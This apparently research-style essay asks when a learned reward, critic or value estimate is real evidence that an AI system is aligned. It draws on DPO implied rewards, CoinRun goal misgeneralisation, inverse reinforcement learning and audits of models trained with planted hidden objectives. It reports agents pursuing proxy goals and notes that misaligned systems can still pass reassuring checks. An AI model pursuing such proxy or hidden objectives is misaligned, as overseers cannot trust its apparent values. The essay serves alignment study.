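One can calculate a reward from the probabilities a language model gives to responses, without searching its activations. This reward seems to govern the policy automatically, since the policy itself defines it.

The calculation comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy when training penalises movement away from an initial policy $\pi_0$. Solving that formula for the reward $r$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives

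$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. The remaining term is the implied reward, which is high for responses that training has made more likely and low for those it has made less likely.

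Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train a policy without a separate reward model. It assumes that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the responses' rewards and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It substitutes the implied rewards into this expression and adjusts the policy so that the predicted probabilities fit people's recorded choices. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the network represents both the language model and the reward.

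But an implied reward can be right while the policy behaves badly. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training has changed the probabilities of two answers as follows.

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 1% | 20% |
| Probability after training | 2% | 10% |
| Implied reward | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The implied reward ranks the answers correctly and predicts that people will prefer the good one 80% of the time, but the trained model still writes the bad answer five times as often as the good one.

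The implied reward also depends on the initial policy. If that policy had given each answer a probability of 5%, the same trained policy would have implied rewards of −0.92 for the good answer and 0.69 for the bad one. Two models that behave identically can therefore have implied rewards that rank the same answers in opposite orders.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. They used probabilities rather than implied rewards because a model draws its responses from its probabilities. Most of the preference-trained chat models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one dataset, four models scored 53–54% after an adjustment for length and 40–42% without it. Length lowers the unadjusted scores somewhat, because people usually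 prefer the longer answer and longer texts have lower probabilities. Still, the researchers calculated that perfect training would typically have produced unadjusted scores of 93–99%.

DPO can lower its loss substantially without correcting the policy's ranking of two answers. The loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $y_1$ is the preferred answer. In the example, training lowered this loss from 0.69 to 0.22. The loss would have to fall below 0.049 for the good answer to become more likely than the bad one, because the initial policy favoured the bad answer by a factor of 20. Chen and colleagues proved the general version of this threshold. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly.

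In one study, a model's ranking accuracy and its win rate (how often a judge prefers its responses to another model's) rose together early in training. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, its ranking accuracy kept improving while its win rate fell. An engineer who tracked only ranking accuracy would have thought the model was still getting better.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implied reward with a separately trained reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. The two were about equally accurate on data similar to the training data. On unfamiliar data, the implied reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the difference to the implied reward's dependence on exact wording. Training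 that raises the implied reward of one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged, or even lower it. The weakness seems fairly specific, because implied rewards did as well as separate reward models, or better, when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code.

Razin and colleagues also produced the clearest example of a policy that fails even though its implied reward is accurate. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where only one route in each pair visited every point once and returned to the start. On new networks, the implied reward was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a correct route when it had to write one itself.

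Their theorem explains how this can happen. A model can give every correct answer a higher implied reward than every incorrect one, by a margin $\delta$, while raising the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. When $\delta = \beta$, this factor is about 2.7, so correct answers that start with a total probability of one in a billion can end with less than three in a billion.

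The model in this experiment lacked an ability, and nobody would call that misalignment. But an engineer who never asked the model for a route would have thought its implied reward looked just as good.

### When the actor and the critic learn different goals

PPO's critic is a separate output, so researchers can compare its values with what the policy does. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun. They first computed the critic's average value for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The values rose sharply at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to predict reward from the end of the level, where the coin had always been.

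They then replaced the wall at the end with one the character could walk through. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an agent governed by its critic should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. The agent walked straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and neither had learned to pursue the coin.

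The difference is less strange given what each had to learn. The critic had to predict future reward, which depended on how close the character was to the end of the level. The policy had to pick the better action, which was usually to move right. No training level continued beyond the wall, so training never penalised the critic and policy for disagreeing there.

The evidence comes from one game and one deliberately odd situation, and the policy was no longer learning. If training had continued with the new wall, the falling values beyond it would have produced negative temporal-difference errors, which might have taught the agent to stay near the wall. The critic influences a PPO policy only through these training updates. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

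### Critics as the seat of values

One reply, which Seth Herd makes in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, is that we should build systems in which the critic governs behaviour. Herd suggests that human preferences may largely come from a critic in the brain, which would make a person's "values" estimates of future reward, much like those in reinforcement learning. If an AI system chose its plans by such estimates, engineers would have a convenient place to read and change its values. For example, they could prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic so that the critic rated flourishing as highly as possible.

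Much of the evidence comes from experiments on dopamine in animals, where the rewards are simple and arrive soon. Herd acknowledges that applying the idea to abstract human values is an extrapolation. He also notes that engineers would still have to decide what the system should value and find the right concepts inside it, and that its values might shift later. Herd thinks that a system able to choose its own subgoals would be dangerous, but expects developers to build such systems anyway.

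A reader objected that heroin would strongly excite most people's reward systems, but it would be wrong to say that most people prefer it. In the reader's view, a person's aversion to heroin is a learned habit of the actor, which reflects how the critic has responded over that person's life. Someone who examined only the reward circuitry would find a high rating for heroin and miss the aversion.

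Herd replied that the critic is involved in the refusal, because people imagine the addiction that would follow and the critic rates it very badly. Suppose the critic rates the first hour after taking the drug at +10 and the following year at −50. A planner that looks only an hour ahead gets a total of +10 and takes the drug, while one that predicts the whole year gets −40 and refuses. The critic is the same in both cases, so knowing its ratings isn't enough to predict the choice, even if those ratings determine whether each plan is accepted. We would also need to know which plans the system considers and what consequences it expects.

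By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed that the actor controls much of what people do and that the critic helped train it. They still disagreed about how often the critic directly influences decisions. Herd thinks it does whenever a person compares imagined outcomes, but that it may not when a person acts out of habit.

Herd regards Steven Byrnes's theory of brain-like AI as consistent with the proposal. Byrnes describes how planning can turn into habit. A person may put on their shoes because they imagine walking to a shop and eating sweets ten minutes later. After many such trips, putting on the shoes may feel worthwhile without any thought of sweets. The brain's value function rates an imagined future in the first case and supplies a stored value for the present action in the second. Byrnes thinks most of the danger from advanced AI comes from systems that plan by rating imagined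 futures, and the governance premise is most plausible for those systems.

In this picture, reward comes from outside the agent and changes the value function after the agent acts. The agent pursues whatever its current value function rates highly, which may or may not include reward.

Alex Turner had made a similar argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a robot receives a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers that pressing a button also triggers the reward, its training has given it no reason to press the button. Turner also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that seek reward. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object in view, training selects just as strongly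 for agents that go to red objects.

CoinRun fits this account well. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but the reward strengthened its tendency to move right. For policies trained this way, we can't assume that either the reward function or the critic describes the agent's goal.

Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO. Critics of the essay replied that this leaves out humans and planning systems like AlphaZero, which search for actions with high estimated value. Turner has since become somewhat less confident about language models as well, because they learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about how to get it.

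The disagreement is therefore largely about which systems people have in mind. Herd's proposal needs a critic that rates plans when the system acts, while Turner's essay describes policies that act without using one. MuZero falls in between, because its search uses a value network but spends most of its time on actions the policy already favours. The search can't choose a good plan it never explores, however highly the value network would have rated it.

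### New situations and rival objectives

Even if the engineer has identified a real value estimate and it governs the system, the estimate could be right only in familiar situations. Whether it stays right elsewhere depends heavily on what varied during training. In CoinRun, the agents went for the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level, and the agent pursued coins anywhere.

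A little variety in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

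The original CoinRun levels also show why a correct estimate may not settle what the objective is. The objective could be to touch the coin, touch the wall, or get as far right as possible, and in training an agent that achieved one achieved all three at nearly the same moment. If a reward of 10 is ten steps away and $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct value is about 9.04 for all three, so a critic that outputs 9.04 is right about each. No amount of data from those levels could distinguish the objectives.

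Many pairs of rewards are indistinguishable for a harmless reason. One may be a rescaled or shaped version of the other, so both favour the same policies everywhere. Langosco and colleagues, following earlier work by Amin and Singh, distinguish this from the case in which two rewards agree only in situations the agent has met. Rewards for reaching the coin, the wall or the far right belong to the second case, because they stop agreeing once someone moves the coin.

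It is especially hard to tell from values whether something is an end or a means. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Suppose each chest is worth 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and an agent with a key will open a chest in two steps. The correct value is 0.81, all of it due to the chest. An engineer who saw high values whenever the agent held a key couldn't tell whether the key was a means or an end. The two cases would give different values once the chests ran out, when the correct value of a key falls to zero.

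The trained agents treated keys partly as ends in themselves. They had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Some became distracted by the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys they were carrying, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the icons.

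A reward model can score means as if they were ends before any policy learns from it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. If raters reward an assistant for citing sources because they believe citations make answers more accurate, the reward model may score citations highly even when they add nothing. An engineer who shares that belief would probably find nothing wrong with the reward model.

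A system trained on an ambiguous reward may still choose the right objective. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which the training reward didn't specify.

### From a wrong-looking estimate to a misaligned policy

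An engineer might instead find an estimate that looks wrong and conclude that the policy is misaligned. This inference also requires evidence that the estimate is actually wrong and that the error affects what the system does.

Some estimates only look wrong. Suppose an agent is rewarded for being high up and is sitting at the top of a slide. Its reward is high, but the correct value is low because it will soon be at the bottom. Byrnes described the danger as a value function that differs from the reward function, then accepted a reader's correction that the two should differ. Similarly, a reward model with shaped or shifted scores may look badly wrong and still favour the right policy.

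Other estimates are wrong in ways that hardly affect behaviour. The simulated robots learned to walk with critics that were off by about half. The chat models that Chen and colleagues tested ranked many pairs of answers wrongly but could still write responses that people liked. A long answer from a dataset may be so improbable that the model would never write it, so ranking two such answers in the wrong order would not change what users see.

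A wrong reward in training doesn't guarantee a bad policy either. The one-legged robot learned to hop from recordings with inverted rewards because pessimistic training kept it close to good behaviour. Turner's argument applies here too, because a policy doesn't simply copy the reward that trained it.

The inference is much stronger when the system uses the estimate to choose its actions and the error changes how it ranks the options it is likely to consider. It is also strong when a reward model gives its highest scores to bad outputs and the policy will train on it for a long time, since it may eventually find those outputs.

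A wrong estimate can be a useful warning even when it has no effect on the system's actions. The CoinRun critic's values barely changed when a coin appeared, and the policy also ignored coins. Both had learned from levels in which the coin never moved, so an error in one was a reason to suspect an error in the other. But the critic was a poor guide to what the agent would do instead, because anyone who relied on its values would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

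## When a learned reward or value is good evidence of alignment

A reward or value estimate that looks right is evidence of alignment only if misaligned systems produce it less often than aligned ones. In the original CoinRun levels, for example, a correct critic was no evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin, because the same values fitted other objectives equally well.

### How much a reassuring sign is worth

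By Bayes' rule, a reassuring sign is stronger evidence of alignment the less often it appears in misaligned systems. In an example with invented figures, an engineer checks 100 aligned and 100 misaligned systems for a critic that rates admitting a mistake above hiding it, and finds one in 90 of the aligned systems. If 70 of the misaligned systems also have such a critic, then 90 of the 160 systems with one are aligned, or 56%. If only 10 of the misaligned systems have one, the share is 90 of 100, or 90%.

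| Aligned systems with the sign | Misaligned systems with the sign | Chance of alignment if the sign is present | Chance of alignment if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

When 70% of misaligned systems show the sign, the engineer learns more from its absence than from its presence. Five independent signs of this kind would raise a 50% chance of alignment to 78%, but five probes trained on the same labels would probably share most of their mistakes and so raise it less. The starting chance also matters. If one system in ten were aligned, even the better sign would raise the chance of alignment only to 50%.

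Nobody knows how often a learned reward or value looks reassuring in real systems, whether aligned or misaligned. But a reassuring estimate should be rarer in misaligned systems when they use it to act, when tests cover the situations that matter, when tasks are varied enough to identify the objective, and when changing the estimate changes behaviour as predicted.

### Using the estimate to act

Suppose a system estimates the return of several plans and carries out the one with the highest estimate. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the return under the intended reward, the chosen plan is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best plan considered, because the system can overrate the chosen plan by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. A critic that developers drop after training provides no such guarantee, however accurate it is.

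The guarantee requires the system to choose the highest estimate. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an accurate world model is not enough if the agent can use it in any way. In the proof, the model is exact except that it gives one reward as a small $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, so it predicts every policy's return to within $\varepsilon$. An agent that acts differently when that reward is positive rather than zero can then lose a fixed amount of return, however small $\varepsilon$ is. In a variant, the agent takes the good action with the wrong model and the bad action with the correct one.

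The example is contrived, and we can rule it out by assuming that the agent responds smoothly to small changes in its model. But it shows why an engineer needs to know how a system uses an estimate before drawing conclusions from the estimate's accuracy. A system that chooses the plan with the highest estimate needs estimates that are right for every plan it considers, including any unlike those in its training.

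### What competence at many goals reveals

An engineer can check an estimate in only a limited number of situations. If the estimate is of an environment's dynamics, the engineer can instead infer its accuracy from the agent's competence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

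They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy for that goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, where $n$ is called the depth, and it can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

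An experimenter extracts the model by giving the agent goals and watching its choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. Its goal is to win a bet on ten pushes, and its first action selects whether it bets that the door will open at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so a perfect robot bets on that. When $r$ is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the robot switches. It would switch at exactly this point only if the door's chance of opening was between about 65% and 74%. With a hundred pushes, that range would be only about one percentage point wide.

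A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate that the experimenter extracts, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the door example, the error is at most 0.065 for an agent that is perfect on goals of depth 101. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have a good model if the goals are deep enough. At depth 10,001, its error is at most about 0.02.

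The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for the perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The agent may therefore have almost no information about that outcome, and some of the outcomes that matter most for safety are rare.

The theorem also requires goals that look more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state without its policy revealing any useful bound on a transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and it would choose the same action whether two actions' chances of success were 90% and 50% or 2% and 1%.

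When the method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and their average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

All of this concerns dynamics, not goals. The experimenter supplies the goal, and the proof assumes that the agent pursues it competently. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a related theorem about an agent that chooses between two treatments, which also requires knowing the agent's utility in advance. A robot that opens doors to help people needs the same knowledge of doors as one that opens them to escape. An accurate world model is therefore a sign of capability, and would make a misaligned agent more dangerous. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that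 the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

### Extensions and criticisms

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that always chose between alternatives by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as an optimal agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about a world model. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of tasks the agent must be good at.

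The theorem even holds for agents that can't see which state they are in. This is less impressive than it sounds, because once the agent has placed its bet, it can achieve these goals by moving at random, so it only needs to know which bet is better. Cifuentes concedes that the result can fail if goals are defined by what the agent observes. For instance, if every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all goals defined this way without knowing anything about the dynamics.

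*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any realistic agent meets the theorem's assumption. It proves that no deterministic policy that looks only at the current state can keep a single failure rate at every depth unless it is optimal. For example, an agent that is 99% as good as possible at each sub-goal would be about 37% as good as possible after a hundred of them and less than 1% after five hundred. This suggests that a capable agent's knowledge will be uneven, but it doesn't refute the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth and needs competence at only $n$ well-chosen goals.

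Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. At depth 100, their method guaranteed an error of at most 0.0067, compared with 0.0531 under the original bound. They then tested an agent in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops.

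The method needs the true transition probabilities, or good estimates of them, to decide which transitions to certify, so it works best where engineers already have a simulator or plenty of data. Lu and colleagues proved that, elsewhere, one can construct a wrong model under which an incompetent agent's behaviour looks competent. Competence is therefore evidence of accurate knowledge only in the parts of the environment that the tests cover. Similarly, curvature matrices are guaranteed to become accurate only when the steps cover every direction.

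A single task requires much less knowledge. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy contains $n \log m$ bits of information about a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits, just enough to specify one action for each state. This is consistent with value equivalence, which lets a model leave out whatever doesn't affect the values it is used to compute.

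Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Their argument is similar to this example: if a warning light and an alarm always come on together, a planner can predict both without knowing which one triggers the other, but it will need to know once someone disconnects the light. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task or environment they face, so their knowledge of the world must be in their memory of what has happened so far.

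### Working out the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour in a known environment. If the agent is observed in only one environment, several different rewards can usually explain what it does. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest route to square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also like square $y$, which it passes on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is eleven steps away and $y$ is four, it must value $y$.

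Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can design environments freely needs surprisingly few of them. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent acts optimally in every environment.

1. The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Repeating this with the winners, as in a knockout tournament, identifies the best state. A similar tournament identifies the worst.
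2. In each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If it refuses a 25% chance of the best state but accepts a 50% chance, then on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, staying is worth between 0.25 and 0.5.
3. Each new environment halves this range for every state at once.

With 1,000 states, about 27 environments would determine every reward to within 1% of the scale. The scale and zero point would remain unknown, since neither affects behaviour. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so no experiment can rule it out.

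Real experimenters have much less control. In Amin and Singh's tests on a ten-by-ten grid, the experimenter could only add or remove walls. The best method that used a single layout misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average, where the highest reward was 10. Moving the coin in CoinRun was the same kind of experiment.

Changing how much the agent cares about the future can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that usually take the best action but sometimes take others, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets the amount of randomness. They proved that for any such policy and any function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the reward

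$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

makes that policy optimal and $v$ its value function. The terms that contain $v$ are a form of potential-based shaping. A policy observed in one environment therefore reveals nothing about the agent's values. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards, and the action probabilities supply only 300 independent numbers.

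Two discount factors can be enough to remove this freedom. Suppose the agent that hoarded keys can either pick up a key, which will open a chest one step later, or walk past it and get nothing. Let $x$ be what the key is worth to the agent for its own sake and $y$ what the chest is worth. With $\lambda = 1$, the log-odds that it takes the key are $x + \gamma y$. If they are 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent may want only the key ($x = 1.8$) or only the chest ($y = 2$). At $\gamma = 0.5$, the log-odds would still be 1.8 for the first agent but would fall to 1 for the second. Comparing the two discount factors therefore shows whether the agent values the key as an end or as a means to the chest, which a single value estimate couldn't show.

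Cao and colleagues proved the general result that two discount factors or two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they differ enough. If they are too similar, small measurement errors cause large errors in the estimated reward. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two log-odds changes the estimate of $y$ by 1. Changing the environment is easier than changing the discount factor, because engineers usually can't change the discount factor of a finished policy, and a second policy trained with a different one may learn a different goal.

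### Why near-optimal behaviour matters

These methods infer what an agent wants by assuming that it acts well, or that it departs from acting well in a known way. An agent that collects a coin only when the coin lies on its route may be competent and have no interest in coins, or it may want coins and be bad at getting them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't distinguish such cases when we don't know how rational the agent is.

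Observing an agent in more environments doesn't help identify its reward, because an agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves everywhere like one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because the true combination of reward and planning method may be no simpler than a badly wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as good or rational behaviour, which observation can't supply.

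A wrong assumption about how an agent plans can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. The short-sighted planner described earlier took a drug because it foresaw the +10 of the first hour but not the −50 of the following year. An observer who assumed it had perfect foresight would conclude that it rated the year at −10 or better. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard assumptions about how agents behave are wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments in which wrong assumptions led to large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the assumptions improved.

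The theorem on general agents is better supported here because the experimenter sets the goals, so anyone can measure how often the agent achieves them. An agent's competence can't be measured this way if its goal is unknown.

### Changing the estimate and watching the behaviour

If engineers can change a system's internal estimates, they can test whether it uses them to choose. A good test involves specific predictions. Suppose a system seems to rate plan A at 6 and plan B at 5, and chooses A. Raising B's rating by 2 should make it switch to B, while raising it by 0.5 should not. Raising both ratings by 2 should change nothing. A system that passes all three tests is very probably using the ratings to choose. If its performance merely collapses, the engineers may have broken something else.

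Xu and colleagues used a cruder test, switching value neurons off. Some of their further results fit the idea of a value system. Switching off value neurons in early layers stopped the dopamine neurons in later layers from tracking changes in the chance of success, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The value neurons also overlapped barely more than chance with the neurons that a next-token probe relied on. But the harm varied greatly between layers. Switching off value neurons in one layer reduced accuracy on MATH-500 to 37.0%, and in another to 1.2%. The fall to 1.2% looks more like the result of a general breakdown than of an inaccurate estimate of the chance of success.

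*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracted a direction in a model's activations for each of ten human values, such as security, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. It then steered the model by adding a multiple of that direction while the model answered a questionnaire and responded to dilemmas. Directions extracted from English text also worked in other languages, though moderately less strongly, so they don't just encode particular English words. *BACH-V* (2026) gives a model the same choice many times and measures how the probabilities of its answers shift as the steering gets stronger.

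These designs come closer to the ideal test because they predict the direction of the change. However, the values here are concepts such as security, not estimates of future reward. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* also chose the layer that gave the highest questionnaire scores, so the dilemmas are the fairer test. And a model that picks a different answer to a written question may not act differently when it has a task to do. Beckmann and colleagues' edits to the taxi model are a better example of a link to action because they changed where the taxi went.

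Even a perfect causal test can't show that the estimate is right in new situations.

### Testing the tests

To apply Bayes' rule, engineers need to know how often misaligned systems pass a test. They could estimate this by testing models whose objectives they already know. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, and auditors then try to discover it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, and *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

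Such studies need many models. Suppose a reassuring sign appears in 90% of aligned models and in 2 of 20 models with a planted bad objective. The true rate among misaligned models could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Finding the sign in a new model would raise a 50% probability that it is aligned to between 74% and 99%. The planted objectives also have to resemble the ones that arise by accident, because if they are easier to find, the study will overstate how well the test works.

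### Four systems compared

Suppose engineers find the same reassuring sign in four different systems: a learned estimate that rates owning up to a mistake above hiding it.

| System | Does the estimate affect the output? | What the sign mainly shows | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model whose PPO critic the developers discarded | Only through past training | What the training reward favoured | Give the model new chances to hide a mistake |
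| Language model with a reward model that picks its best draft | Yes, directly | Which of two drafts would win | Look for bad drafts with high scores |
| Planner with a learned value function | Yes, through the search | How the planner rates the outcomes it predicts | Check its predictions and the plans it considers |
| Language model with a value probe | Unknown | What someone can read from the activations | Raise and lower the estimate |

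The discarded critic is the weakest evidence about what the system will do. If it predicted returns accurately, admitting mistakes earned more reward than hiding them in the situations that training covered. That makes it less likely that the model learned to hide mistakes because doing so was rewarded. But the policy may have learned something else from the same reward, as a policy did in CoinRun, so the engineers would learn more by testing the model itself.

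With the reward model, the sign directly affects which draft is chosen, but the policy still has to write a suitable one. If it owns up in 5% of its drafts, the chance that at least one draft does so is 56% with sixteen drafts and 99% with a hundred. Drawing more drafts also makes over-optimisation more likely, so the engineers need to know which drafts get the highest scores, and they can't learn that from how the reward model ranks typical pairs.

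A planner with good values can still hide the mistake if it predicts the consequences badly, like the planner that predicted only the first hour after taking the drug. If its search also favours familiar plans, as MuZero's does, it may never consider admitting the mistake. But when its predictions are accurate and its search is broad, a planner offers the best reason to trust a learned value, because engineers can change the value of one outcome and check that the plans change accordingly.

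A value probe trained on correct and incorrect answers, as in POISE, may assign a high value to admitting a mistake only because such admissions tend to precede correct answers. Engineers would have to show that the model itself uses the estimate. They could also build a system that uses the estimate to help choose its output, since Xu and colleagues show that dopamine neurons can guide a search over possible reasoning steps.
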